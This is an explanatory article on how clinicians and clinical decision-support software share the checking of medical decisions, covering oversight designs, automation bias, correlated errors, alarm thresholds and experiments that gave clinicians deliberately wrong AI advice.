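# How clinicians and automated systems jointly supervise clinical decisions, and how that supervision fails

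## How a clinician and an automated system share the checking of a decision

In joint supervision, a clinician and an automated system both help check the same clinical decision. The system is usually clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician advice, a warning, a risk score or a draft about a particular patient. For example, a radiologist may read a scan that software has already marked, or prescribing software may warn a doctor about an allergy. Software is fast and doesn't tire, and the clinician knows the patient, so together they should miss less than either would alone, but this depends largely on how they divide the work.

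*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a routine case. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule, a small lump, that looks like a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist rejects it, they must document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the nodule does turn out to be cancer, treatment starts late and the endocrinologist may be liable for the delay.

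Even a good tool's flag could easily be wrong. According to Moorthy (2026), *Evaluation and Management of Thyroid Nodules*, fewer than 10% of thyroid nodules are malignant, and most of those are tiny, slow-growing tumours that rarely affect survival. Among 1,000 nodules with 100 cancers, the top of that range, a hypothetical tool that flags 90% of the cancers and 10% of the benign nodules would raise 90 correct flags and 90 false ones. If an endocrinologist trusted all 180 flags, 90 people would have needless tests, but ignoring them all would discard 90 correct warnings.

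Supervising a decision involves four powers: proposing it, checking it against the evidence, vetoing it and acting on it. The software proposes that the nodule is suspicious. Because it has read the same images, its flag is also a check on the endocrinologist's own reading. The endocrinologist can check the flag, veto it, and decide whether to order the biopsy. The clinician formally has nearly all the power, but a veto requires paperwork, which makes it harder to use. *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, from the Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program, summarises a commentary that lists four things a clinician needs for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. An endocrinologist with full authority but only four minutes per patient lacks at least the time.

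### Five ways to divide the work

Most joint supervision takes one of five forms, though real products often mix them.

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who checks | Who can veto | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system advises | System | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician |
| The system watches and warns | Clinician | System | Usually nobody but the clinician | Clinician |
| The system sorts cases | System, by ranking them | Clinician, case by case | Clinician, for cases seen in time | System on the queue, clinician on the patient |
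| The clinician approves drafts | System | Clinician | Clinician | Clinician, by signing or sending |
| The system acts within limits | System | Clinician, by monitoring | Clinician, if quick enough | System |

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes breast screening in which software advises a radiologist by flagging likely abnormalities on mammograms. The radiologist reviews the image, considers the patient's history and decides whether to recommend more tests. The radiologist may see the image and the software's output together (simultaneous reading), or judge the image first, then see the output and possibly revise that judgment (sequential reading). Only sequential reading makes it possible to see afterwards what the software changed, because the radiologist first forms a judgment without it.

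Prescribing software reverses these roles by checking the doctor's decision. If a doctor orders penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy, the software shows a warning before the order goes through. The doctor can usually override the warning (an override is a clinician's rejection of a system's advice or warning), but some programs block certain orders outright. When no warning appears, the doctor can't tell whether the order is safe or the software has no rule for it.

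Automated sorting of cases is less visible than automated advice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) discusses a tool that analyses CT scans of the head for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. A radiologist can treat this output as advice. A hospital can also use the probability to move likely bleeds to the top of the reading queue, so that the software determines how soon a human looks at each scan. If the tool ranks a real bleed low, the scan waits, and no clinician overrides the ranking because none has yet seen a reason to disagree with it. Gaube and colleagues note that fully automated triage could leave very little human involvement. A notice from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, lists software for triage and notification separately from software for detection and diagnosis.

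Drafting has spread with generative AI, software that writes text. A patient sends a question, the software drafts a reply, and a clinician accepts, rejects or revises it. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes this as a shift in the clinician's role from decision-maker to reviewer. A reviewer can see the errors in a draft but also has to notice what it leaves out. AHRQ also points to the generation effect, the finding that people remember information better when they have produced it themselves. A clinician who relies on software to write the notes may therefore recall less about the patient when reviewing the next draft.

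The last arrangement lets the software act. In another of Baum and Laux's examples, an early-warning system in intensive care monitors patients and raises alerts without anyone's approval, while a clinician can override its priorities, adjust its thresholds or escalate a case it has missed. This system only raises alarms, but software could do much more. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range from purely informational outputs, such as a risk score, to prescribing a drug or starting a set of clinical orders with no human step in between.

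### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers, lawyers and regulators often describe these arrangements with two phrases. With a human in the loop, a person must act or approve before each output takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by default while a person monitors it and can step in. Writers use both phrases loosely, and Baum and Laux argue that the image of a person near a loop hides what matters, which is the causal role of the person's act. A person in the loop is a gate, because the process can't produce an effective output without their contribution, while a person on the loop is a switch who can prevent or change outputs that the process would otherwise produce.

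Suppose the software drafts a biopsy referral for the nodule, and the referral goes out only once the endocrinologist signs it. If the endocrinologist is off sick, nothing happens. Now suppose the software sends the referral after 24 hours unless the endocrinologist cancels it. If the endocrinologist is off sick, the patient gets a biopsy. The screens might look almost identical, but the first design treats a lack of response as refusal and the second treats it as approval. A well-known scale of automation, which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, puts these designs at levels 5 and 6. Baum and Laux see the step between them as a change in kind, though the scale counts it as one more increase in machine authority.

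A clinician can supervise an automated system by watching its outputs in real time, reading its logs every week, or setting limits in advance, such as the range of doses the software may choose from. The clinician can then revise those limits after seeing how the system behaves. Baum and Laux count all three as ways of being on the loop, but only real-time watching lets the clinician step in for the current patient, by stopping an output before it reaches them. Weekly log review can only improve the handling of later patients.

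One person can also hold both positions. The radiologist in the bleeding example is in the loop for the diagnosis, since no report exists until the radiologist writes it, but at best on the loop for the queue. So a claim that a hospital "has a human in the loop" is not very informative unless it specifies the decision.

The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, though Toro-Tobon and colleagues doubt that this can serve as a failsafe. Baum and Laux object that a person who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without real judgment, counts as being in the loop without providing any oversight. Someone on the loop, who monitors the system and has the time and skill to intervene, may protect patients better. But monitoring is also difficult, because it demands sustained attention from someone who has little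 to do.

### What can go wrong with the nodule

If the nodule is really a cyst and the endocrinologist orders a biopsy because the software flagged it, that is a commission error, which means acting on a system's wrong advice. If the nodule is a cancer that the endocrinologist would have caught alone but misses because the software did not flag it, that is an omission error. Omission errors are probably harder to count. The benign result of a needless biopsy stays on file, whereas a missed cancer may surface years later, when nobody remembers that software was used in the examination.

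Automation bias means giving a system's output more weight than the other available evidence warrants, and it can produce both kinds of error. If the tool is better than this endocrinologist at judging such nodules, deferring to it is a sensible policy rather than a bias, even though it will sometimes produce a commission error. To show bias, a researcher has to know how reliable the output was and what other evidence the clinician had. AHRQ adds that people over-rely on automation most under time pressure and heavy workload. Those conditions also lead hospitals to buy the software.

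Complacency means checking a system less often or less closely because it is usually right. After the software and the endocrinologist have agreed on several hundred nodules, the endocrinologist starts to glance at the images instead of studying them, and misses the software's rare mistake. Clinicians can also develop alert fatigue, responding less to warnings after many have been irrelevant or false. An endocrinologist who has seen 90 false flags dismisses the next one, which marks a cancer. Setting the tool's threshold to flag fewer nodules reduces false alarms, but it also leaves more cancers unflagged, and the clinician may have come to find the absence of a flag reassuring.

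In diffusion of responsibility, each checker makes less effort because another is present, even if the other has no track record. The endocrinologist reads a little faster, expecting the software to catch any mistakes. On the software's side, the reduced effort comes from the people who build and install it, who may tolerate a higher error rate because a specialist will look at every case. Both parties can be acting reasonably given what they assume about each other, but the patient still gets less than two full checks.

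Deskilling, the loss of a clinician's unaided ability after regular use of a system, takes longer to develop. It would show only when the software is down or wrong and the endocrinologist has to rate a nodule alone. The good outcome is complementarity, in which the clinician and the system together do better than either does alone. This is a demanding standard, since a pair can beat the unaided clinician and still do worse than the software alone.

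### Origins in aviation and process control

Most of this vocabulary comes from outside medicine. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about industrial process control, where designers automated the normal running of a plant and left the operator responsible for abnormal conditions. She argued that this can expand the problems with the human operator rather than eliminate them. The operator has to monitor the plant and take over when something goes wrong, with skills they have rarely used. Bainbridge also observed that the operator's contribution may become more crucial as the control system becomes more advanced.

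Parasuraman and Riley (1997) sorted the ways people relate to automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions, while disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, noted that research had often found both misuse and disuse. Skitka and colleagues (1999) applied the distinction between omission and commission errors to people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task.

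Disuse deserves as much attention in medicine as misuse. In a scenario from AHRQ, a smartwatch alerted a 72-year-old woman to an abnormal heart rhythm three times in a month. She felt fine, didn't trust the watch and didn't call her doctor, and her electrocardiogram at the next visit was normal. One normal electrocardiogram does not rule out a rhythm problem that comes and goes, so it is unclear whether she was right to ignore the alerts.

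That uncertainty is one difference between a clinic and a control room. A plant operator who misjudges an alarm often finds out within minutes, but an endocrinologist who overrides a flag and orders no biopsy may never learn whether the flag was right, and so has little chance to work out how far to trust the tool. Findings from cockpits and plants are a reasonable guide to what clinicians might do, but a weaker guide to how quickly they would correct their mistakes.

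### How common these systems are

In the United States, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP (2025), the federal office for health information technology. They most commonly used it to predict how inpatients' health would change or what risks they faced. Fewer hospitals, 31.5%, had generative AI in their records system in 2024, and a further 24.7% planned to adopt it within a year, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* in Becker's Hospital Review.

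More recent figures are for products rather than users. The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised, and FDA's *CDRH New* (2026) records an update on 4 September 2026. IntuitionLabs, a vendor that tracks the list, puts the updated total at 1,614, compared with the 1,247 reported in July 2025 by FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. The FDA cautions that the list is not comprehensive. The list also omits much of what clinicians now use. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that hospitals often develop their own emergency risk scores outside device regulation, and that the generative tools in primary care are often general-purpose products that no device regulator has reviewed. None of the devices on the list uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*.

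Evidence on whether the second checker helps comes from mathematical theory, laboratory experiments (some with deliberately wrong advice), pooled comparisons, trials with patients, hospital records, accident investigations, pilots of software that acts by itself, and studies of blame and law. Counts of hospitals and products don't show whether it helps. These sources of evidence sometimes conflict, partly because a clinician who knows a researcher is watching may check a flag differently than at the end of a long shift.

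## What theory predicts when two checkers share a task

A problem gets past joint supervision only when the system and the clinician both miss it. The probability of that is

P(both miss) = P(system misses) × P(clinician misses | system misses)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The last term is the clinician's miss rate on the cases the system has missed, which can be very different from the clinician's miss rate overall.

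Suppose software misses 10% of cancers and a clinician misses 20%. If their misses are independent, the clinician also misses 20% of the cancers that the software missed, and 2% of all cancers get past both. If the clinician instead misses 80% of the cancers that the software missed, 8% get past both, which is little better than the 10% the software would miss alone. The clinician's overall miss rate is 20% in both cases, so a hospital can't tell them apart from each checker's accuracy alone.

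In theory, adding a second checker catches many more errors if the two work independently. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, calculates that if one inspector spots 70% of faulty components, two independent inspectors would spot 91% and three 97.3%, but warns that people who repeat each other's work are rarely independent. Downer (2009), in *When failure is an option*, similarly argues that regulators of aircraft and other complex systems rely on assumptions about redundancy that lead to imperfect predictions of what it achieves in practice.

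Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second readers of mammograms from 220 women. An AI system or another radiologist had read each case first, and the second readers could see the first reader's marks. The second reader missed the cancer in 13 of the 316 readings where the first reader had found it, and in 32 of the 52 where the first reader had missed it. Both readers therefore missed the cancer in 8.7% of readings, compared with the 1.7% expected from independent readers with the same overall miss rates (14% and 12%). These figures pool human and AI first readers, and they don't show why the misses overlapped so much. Some cancers may be hard for everyone to see, or the second readers may have searched less because someone had already looked.

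### Cases that are hard for both

Software engineers ran into the first of these problems in the 1980s, when they hoped to make programs safer by having several teams write separate versions, which they assumed would fail independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions through a million tests each in 1986 and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had explained why the year before. Some inputs are harder than others, and even differently designed programs fail on the hard ones.

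A clinician and a system can miss many of the same cancers even when neither influences the other. Suppose 10% of cancers are hard to see. The software misses 82% of the hard ones and 2% of the rest, or 10% overall. The clinician misses 92% of the hard ones and 12% of the rest, or 20% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both miss 7.8% of all cancers, and nearly all of those are hard to see.

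That example is deliberately extreme. Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI models on cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram. The cancers that both radiologists had missed were harder for the models too, but the models still detected 83% and 80% of them, compared with 90% and 87% of the cancers the programme had caught. All the missed cancers in the sample were found at a later screening round, and those that caused symptoms between rounds might have been even harder to detect.

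Two AI systems are probably right and wrong on the same cases more often than an AI system and a person are. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) asked people and four AI models to judge whether images were synthetic, and measured how closely each pair's correct and incorrect answers matched, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect match. Pairs of models scored between 0.66 and 0.84, while people scored 0.26 to 0.34 with any one model. In *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023), if the better of two answers were always chosen, pairing a machine with a person would have improved accuracy more than pairing it with a second machine, even though the person was less accurate than the second machine. The person alone was right on 82% of images, and the best possible human-machine pair on 96%.

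Neither study was clinical. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written medical cases that points to the same conclusion, but they warn that a language model trained on text by clinicians may pick up the habits of thought that mislead clinicians. A hospital that buys a second AI product to check its first may therefore get less protection than it expects. A clinician would probably be a better second checker, provided they actually check.

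### Less effort because someone else is checking

Diffusion of responsibility, or social loafing, also makes two checkers miss more of the same problems. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants monitored an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Participants with a partner who expected to be judged only on the team's result made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even with their results combined, partners did no better than one person working alone.

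A loss of that size can cancel out the benefit of a second checker. If a lone monitor catches 90% of failures and each member of a pair catches a quarter fewer (67.5%), the pair together catches about 89% if their misses are independent. In this study, participants who expected feedback on their own performance checked about as much as people working alone, and their teams did better than individuals. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* reports a similar loss and a similar benefit from individual feedback.

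Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the human partner with a robot. Forty-two students searched images of circuit boards for defects, and half of them received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the task, and then it missed five defects. Students working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects, while students working alone found 4.2.

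This experiment comes close to measuring the last term of the joint-miss formula. Of the defects the robot missed, the group working without it missed 16% and the group working with it missed 34%. Both groups faced the same five defects, so difficulty can't explain the gap. The robot missed about 5% of all defects, so its presence roughly doubled the share that would pass both checks, from 0.8% to 1.8%. The students who worked with the robot still uncovered almost all of each board and took their time, so a supervisor watching them would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

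Other experiments found less loafing. In Cymek's 2024 study, volunteers searched for a rare letter E in noisy images that imitated mammograms. When partners couldn't see each other's marks, they worked as hard as people working alone. A pair found 71% of the targets between them, compared with 40% for a lone inspector and about 64% for two lone inspectors combined. In a second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks from a scripted, very reliable first inspector. They spent less time per image than the first inspectors (7.0 seconds against 8.9), but not significantly less than people working alone, and they found about as many of the unmarked targets. With about 20 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate effect. *Idle Minds*, a study of human-AI teams, also found that the effect on loafing varied.

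Cymek suggests that workload may explain the difference, since an earlier experiment that found a large loss gave people several tasks at once. Clinical work is usually more like that experiment than like an hour spent only looking for letters.

Checking less can also be a rational choice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a person who can either accept a system's answer or work the case out. If working it out takes effort, a rational person accepts the answer whenever

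P(system right) ≥ P(human right) − (cost of effort ÷ stakes)

where the stakes are the reward for being right plus the penalty for being wrong. Take a clinician who would be right 90% of the time after a careful reading, and a system that is right 85% of the time. If a careful reading costs 2 units of effort and the stakes are 20, the clinician accepts any answer that is at least 80% likely to be right. They follow the system and become less accurate, even though they know exactly how good it is. Higher stakes shrink the problem, but the stakes in the formula are the clinician's own, and the patient's may be much larger.

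Holstein and colleagues tried to reduce over-reliance on AI by paying bonuses. In their experiment, 180 people classified distorted photographs with AI advice. A bonus for correct independent work reduced over-reliance and improved results when it was offered only on images where the AI was unsure. A flat bonus on every image encouraged people to focus on earning the bonus instead.

A more reliable system doesn't always improve the pair's combined performance. In a model from *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026), a worker makes full effort while the system is unreliable, then cuts back abruptly once its reliability passes a threshold, and total output falls. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) summarises earlier work by Athey and colleagues, who concluded that when an organisation needs people to keep gathering information, it may do best to leave decisions with them, or even to limit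 spending on the AI's reliability.

### What advice adds to a clinician's own judgment

The joint-miss formula describes what gets past both checkers, but a clinician can also reject a correct warning or be talked out of a correct diagnosis. Consider sequential reading in which the clinician revises a judgment only by adopting the system's answer. The gain in accuracy is the errors that advice repairs minus the errors that it causes:

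Repaired = P(clinician wrong) × P(system right | clinician wrong) × P(accepts right advice)

Caused = P(clinician right) × P(system wrong | clinician right) × P(accepts wrong advice)

Suppose a clinician is right in 80% of cases. The system is right in 60% of the cases the clinician gets wrong, and wrong in 8% of the cases the clinician gets right. The clinician accepts half of the advice that contradicts them, whether the advice is right or wrong. Advice then corrects the clinician in 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 6% of cases and misleads them in 0.80 × 0.08 × 0.50 = 3.2%. Together they are right in 82.8% of cases, compared with 80% for the clinician alone and 85.6% for the system alone.

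Complementarity here requires the clinician to tell good advice from bad, not just to trust the system more. As long as the clinician accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, the pair scores between 80% and 85.6%, and it reaches the top of that range only when the clinician always accepts the advice. If the clinician accepted 80% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, the pair would score 88.3%. If the clinician judged the advice perfectly, the pair would score 92%, which is the maximum because both get the other 8% of cases wrong.

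Pairs rarely reach full complementarity in clinical studies, according to a review abstract that Fitton (2025) reproduced in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. The formula also leaves out discussion. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that a person and a system that exchange information may settle on an answer neither initially proposed, which could in principle take them past the ceiling. They add that complementarity is a relative standard, so two poor checkers can meet it if they do less badly together than either does alone.

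### Rare conditions and false flags

Telling good advice from bad is hardest when the condition is rare. Suppose 6 of 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, and the software has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of cancers) and 90% specificity (it leaves 90% of healthy women unflagged). On average, it flags 5.4 of the cancers and 99.4 of the 994 healthy women, so only about 5% of its flags are correct.

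Most of the software's flags are false because only 6 in 1,000 cases are cancers, not because the software is faulty. With the thyroid nodules, where up to 100 in 1,000 were cancers, a tool with the same sensitivity and specificity produced as many true flags as false ones. To reach that ratio at 6 in 1,000, the software would need a specificity of about 99.5%. Sossavi and colleagues got similar figures when they reweighted their results to 6 cancers per 1,000. About 3% of the women whom their pairs recalled for more tests would have had cancer, whether a human or the AI read first. A clinician who dismisses most flags may therefore be reading them correctly, and the high override rates in hospital records don't prove alert fatigue.

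A hospital can change the ratio by choosing how to combine the two checkers. Suppose a clinician with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity joins the same software, and their errors are independent among women with cancer and among women without it. Per 1,000 women:

| Who is recalled | Cancers found (of 6) | False recalls | Share of recalls that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the software flags | 5.4 | 99 | 5% |
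| Anyone the clinician flags | 4.8 | 50 | 9% |
| Anyone either of them flags | 5.9 | 144 | 4% |
| Only those both of them flag | 4.3 | 5 | 47% |

If either checker can flag a case, the pair finds the most cancers but also recalls the most healthy women. If both must agree, the pair makes almost no false recalls but finds fewer cancers than the clinician would alone, because each checker can block the other's correct flags. When a mark by either partner counted, a pair in Cymek's study found many more targets than a lone inspector but also made 3.0 false marks instead of 1.6.

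When the two checkers miss more of the same cancers, the "either may flag" rule finds fewer cancers, but the "both must agree" rule finds more because the checkers veto fewer of each other's correct flags. If 8% of cancers get past both checkers instead of 2%, "either may flag" finds 92% of cancers rather than 98%, while "both must agree" finds 78% rather than 72%.

Many screening programmes avoid both rules by sending disagreements to a third reader. In the table's example, the third reader would see about 141 women per 1,000, nearly all of them healthy, and so would face the rare-condition problem again. Amoei and colleagues recommend that this reader be an independent clinician, because routinely deferring to either side would remove the independence that makes a second check useful.

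### Where to set the alarm

The table treats sensitivity and specificity as fixed, but a hospital can often trade one for the other by moving the software's threshold. Signal detection theory describes that trade. Each case gives the observer some amount of evidence for disease, but the evidence is noisy, so some healthy cases look worse than some diseased ones. The observer says "disease" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. Lowering the criterion catches more disease and raises more false alarms, without making the observer better at telling diseased cases from healthy ones. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*, note that the theory measures accuracy and bias separately and applies equally to a person, a machine or the two together.

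Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, used signal detection theory to model a person working with an automated alarm. Both watch the same process, and some of the noise in what they observe is shared. The alarm threshold was usually set to give the alarm itself the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best one for the pair, because how the person monitors depends on what the alarm does and how busy the person is.

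Suppose a clinician has time to examine 50 flags properly and dismisses the rest unread. The screening software above raises 105 flags, so the clinician examines fewer than half of them and finds 2.6 cancers on average, even if the examination is perfect. With a stricter threshold, the software might flag only 70% of cancers and 2% of healthy women. It would then raise 24 flags, and the clinician would examine them all and find 4.2 cancers on average. The stricter threshold makes the software less sensitive, but the clinician and software together find more cancers. If a second clinician shared the flags, the original threshold would find more.

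The theory also specifies how much a flag should change a clinician's mind. A flag from software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is nine times as likely in a woman with cancer as in a woman without it, so it should multiply the odds of cancer by nine. The clinician should need less evidence of their own before acting on a flagged case, and more before acting on an unflagged one. According to *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022), earlier research suggested that people shift their criterion in the direction of the advice, but by less than they should. This differs from automation bias, though both could occur in the same clinic. Multiplying the odds by nine assumes that the clinician and the software respond to different evidence. If the same misleading shadow influenced both, the flag should raise the odds by less.

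### Letting the software decide who decides

In learning to defer, the system estimates whether it or the clinician is more likely to be right about a case, and hands the case over if the clinician is. CoDoC, from 2023, is a well-known medical example. According to DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, it needs the diagnostic AI's confidence score for each past case, the clinician's reading, and whether the disease was present. From a few hundred such cases, it learns at which confidence scores the AI tends to be more accurate than the clinician. For a new patient, it uses the score to decide whether to accept the AI's answer or pass the case to a clinician.

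DeepMind, which developed CoDoC with Google Research, reports that the system cut false positives by 25% compared with common clinical workflows on a large set of UK mammograms, without missing any more cancers. In simulations where the AI sometimes acted alone, clinicians had to read only a third as many cases. These results all came from historical data, and DeepMind acknowledges that hospitals would still need to learn how clinicians behave when they work with such a system.

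Deferral removes the second check from many cases. If the software decides two-thirds of cases with a 3% error rate, and clinicians decide the rest with a 15% error rate, the overall error rate is 7%, but nobody can catch the software's confident mistakes. The clinicians' error rate also dates from when they read every case. Once they see only the cases that are difficult for the software, they might concentrate harder or lose their sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

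More recent work still depends on assumptions about how errors overlap. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) proposes an adaptive combination of models that agrees with people on some cases and complements them on others. Part of its mathematics assumes that, given the true answer, the person's errors and the model's errors are independent. The paper considers this plausible for easy cases, where human mistakes are mostly random slips, but acknowledges that it can fail when people and models share systematic weaknesses.

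### What has to be measured

The inputs to these formulas have to be measured. Amoei and colleagues propose that each hospital measure how often clinicians' and a language model's errors overlap before it adopts the model. Clinicians would record their diagnoses unaided, the model would diagnose the same cases, and the hospital would count how often both were right, only one was right, or both were wrong. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, clinicians err in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but in the example both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice as many. Amoei and colleagues know of no published audit of this kind that uses a hospital's own cases.

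Such an audit needs many cases because shared errors are too rare to count precisely in a small sample. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected from independence. At the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass that test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. The result can also go out of date, because an update may make the model more accurate on average while shifting its remaining errors onto the cases that clinicians get wrong.

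Even a perfect audit of unaided clinicians wouldn't show how much less carefully they check once the system is running, or how often they accept its advice when it is wrong. Ordinary practice provides few chances to observe clinicians accepting wrong advice. In the worked example of advice, the clinician is right and the system wrong in only 64 of every 1,000 cases, and someone has to establish the true diagnosis to identify them.

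## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

Wrong advice is hard to observe in ordinary practice, so researchers give clinicians cases with an established diagnosis and attach advice to each one, some of it deliberately wrong. They then compare the clinicians' accuracy on cases with wrong advice to their accuracy when the advice is correct or absent.

Comparing wrong advice with correct advice measures a different effect from comparing wrong advice with no advice. Suppose clinicians get 70% of cases right alone, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. A study that compares wrong advice with correct advice will report a loss of 40 percentage points. Half of that loss is help the clinicians didn't receive. Only the other 20 points are harm, meaning that the clinicians would have done better without the system. Some of the best-known experiments compare wrong advice only with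 correct advice.

### A language model with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. Half saw the model's unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers deliberately added errors to the recommendations for three cases. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

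Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. They scored the diagnoses each participant considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given planted errors averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the leading diagnosis alone, the adjusted gap was 18.3 points, though this score gave half credit for a clinically reasonable alternative, according to a copy of the trial's registry entry on MedPath.

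The 14-point loss is an average over six cases, three of which came with unaltered advice. If the whole loss fell on the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points on those cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest lost nothing, those who consulted it lost roughly 40 points per altered case.

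Every physician in the trial had access to advice, so it can't show how much of this loss was harm. Two other trials suggest very different answers. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a 2025 trial with 60 participants, access to an unaltered model raised scores by 27.5 points over conventional resources. If correct advice helped the physicians in Qazi's trial that much, the planted errors left them scoring about as well as they would have without advice. But *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 raised 50 physicians' scores by only 2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If correct advice helped Qazi's physicians by only 2 points, wrong advice left them about 26 points worse off than no advice would have. The three trials used different physicians,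 so neither figure can replace a no-advice group in Qazi's trial.

### Predicting emergencies in intensive care

Morey, Rayo and Woods asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to review 10 historical intensive-care cases each. The researchers describe the study in their essay *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). TDAI's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) reports that the study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. All the displays showed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. One display, the condition without AI, showed only these. A second added the AI's estimate, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care soon, a third added AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, and a fourth added both.

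Participants rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10, and performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who later had an emergency and low ratings to the rest. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and that performance fell by over 100% when the algorithm was most wrong. The researchers' essay gives 53% to 67% for the improvement and 96% to 120% for the decline.

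These percentages are changes in how closely the concern ratings matched the patients' real condition, compared with ratings made without AI. They are not the share of patients who were misdiagnosed, and the participants were not treating anyone. The percentages are also for the cases where the AI was most correct and most misleading, so the average effect must have been smaller.

A loss of more than 100% makes sense if the score is the gap between the ratings for emergency patients and those for stable patients. For example, if nurses without AI rate emergency patients 7 and stable patients 4, the gap is 3. A 60% improvement widens it to 4.8, and a 100% loss reduces it to zero. A 120% loss makes it −0.6, meaning the nurses worry slightly more about the stable patients. That would fit the essay's account that misleading predictions led nurses to mistake emergencies for non-emergencies and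 vice versa.

The algorithm struggled with some cases that nurses handled easily on their own. When it gave a misleading prediction on one of these easy cases, nurses made errors they would have avoided without it, even though the difference in strengths should in theory help a pair do better than either partner. Morey and colleagues don't attribute these errors to laziness. Their follow-up analyses suggest that the participants couldn't reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. If so, this problem differs from the reduced effort of the students who searched circuit boards after a robot, and telling nurses to check more carefully would probably do little about it.

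### Earlier experiments with medical images

The most widely cited measurement is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The researchers showed them a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the researchers had prepared but the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

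| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was correct | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the advice was correct. A hospital that measured its radiologists only while the software was working well could conclude that experience no longer made much difference, even though the very experienced readers were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced ones to give the right rating when the advice was wrong. As in Qazi's trial, these figures compare wrong advice with correct advice, so the drops in accuracy reflect both the loss of helpful advice and the harm done by wrong advice. A wrong BI-RADS rating can also be off by only one category, which is less serious than missing a cancer.

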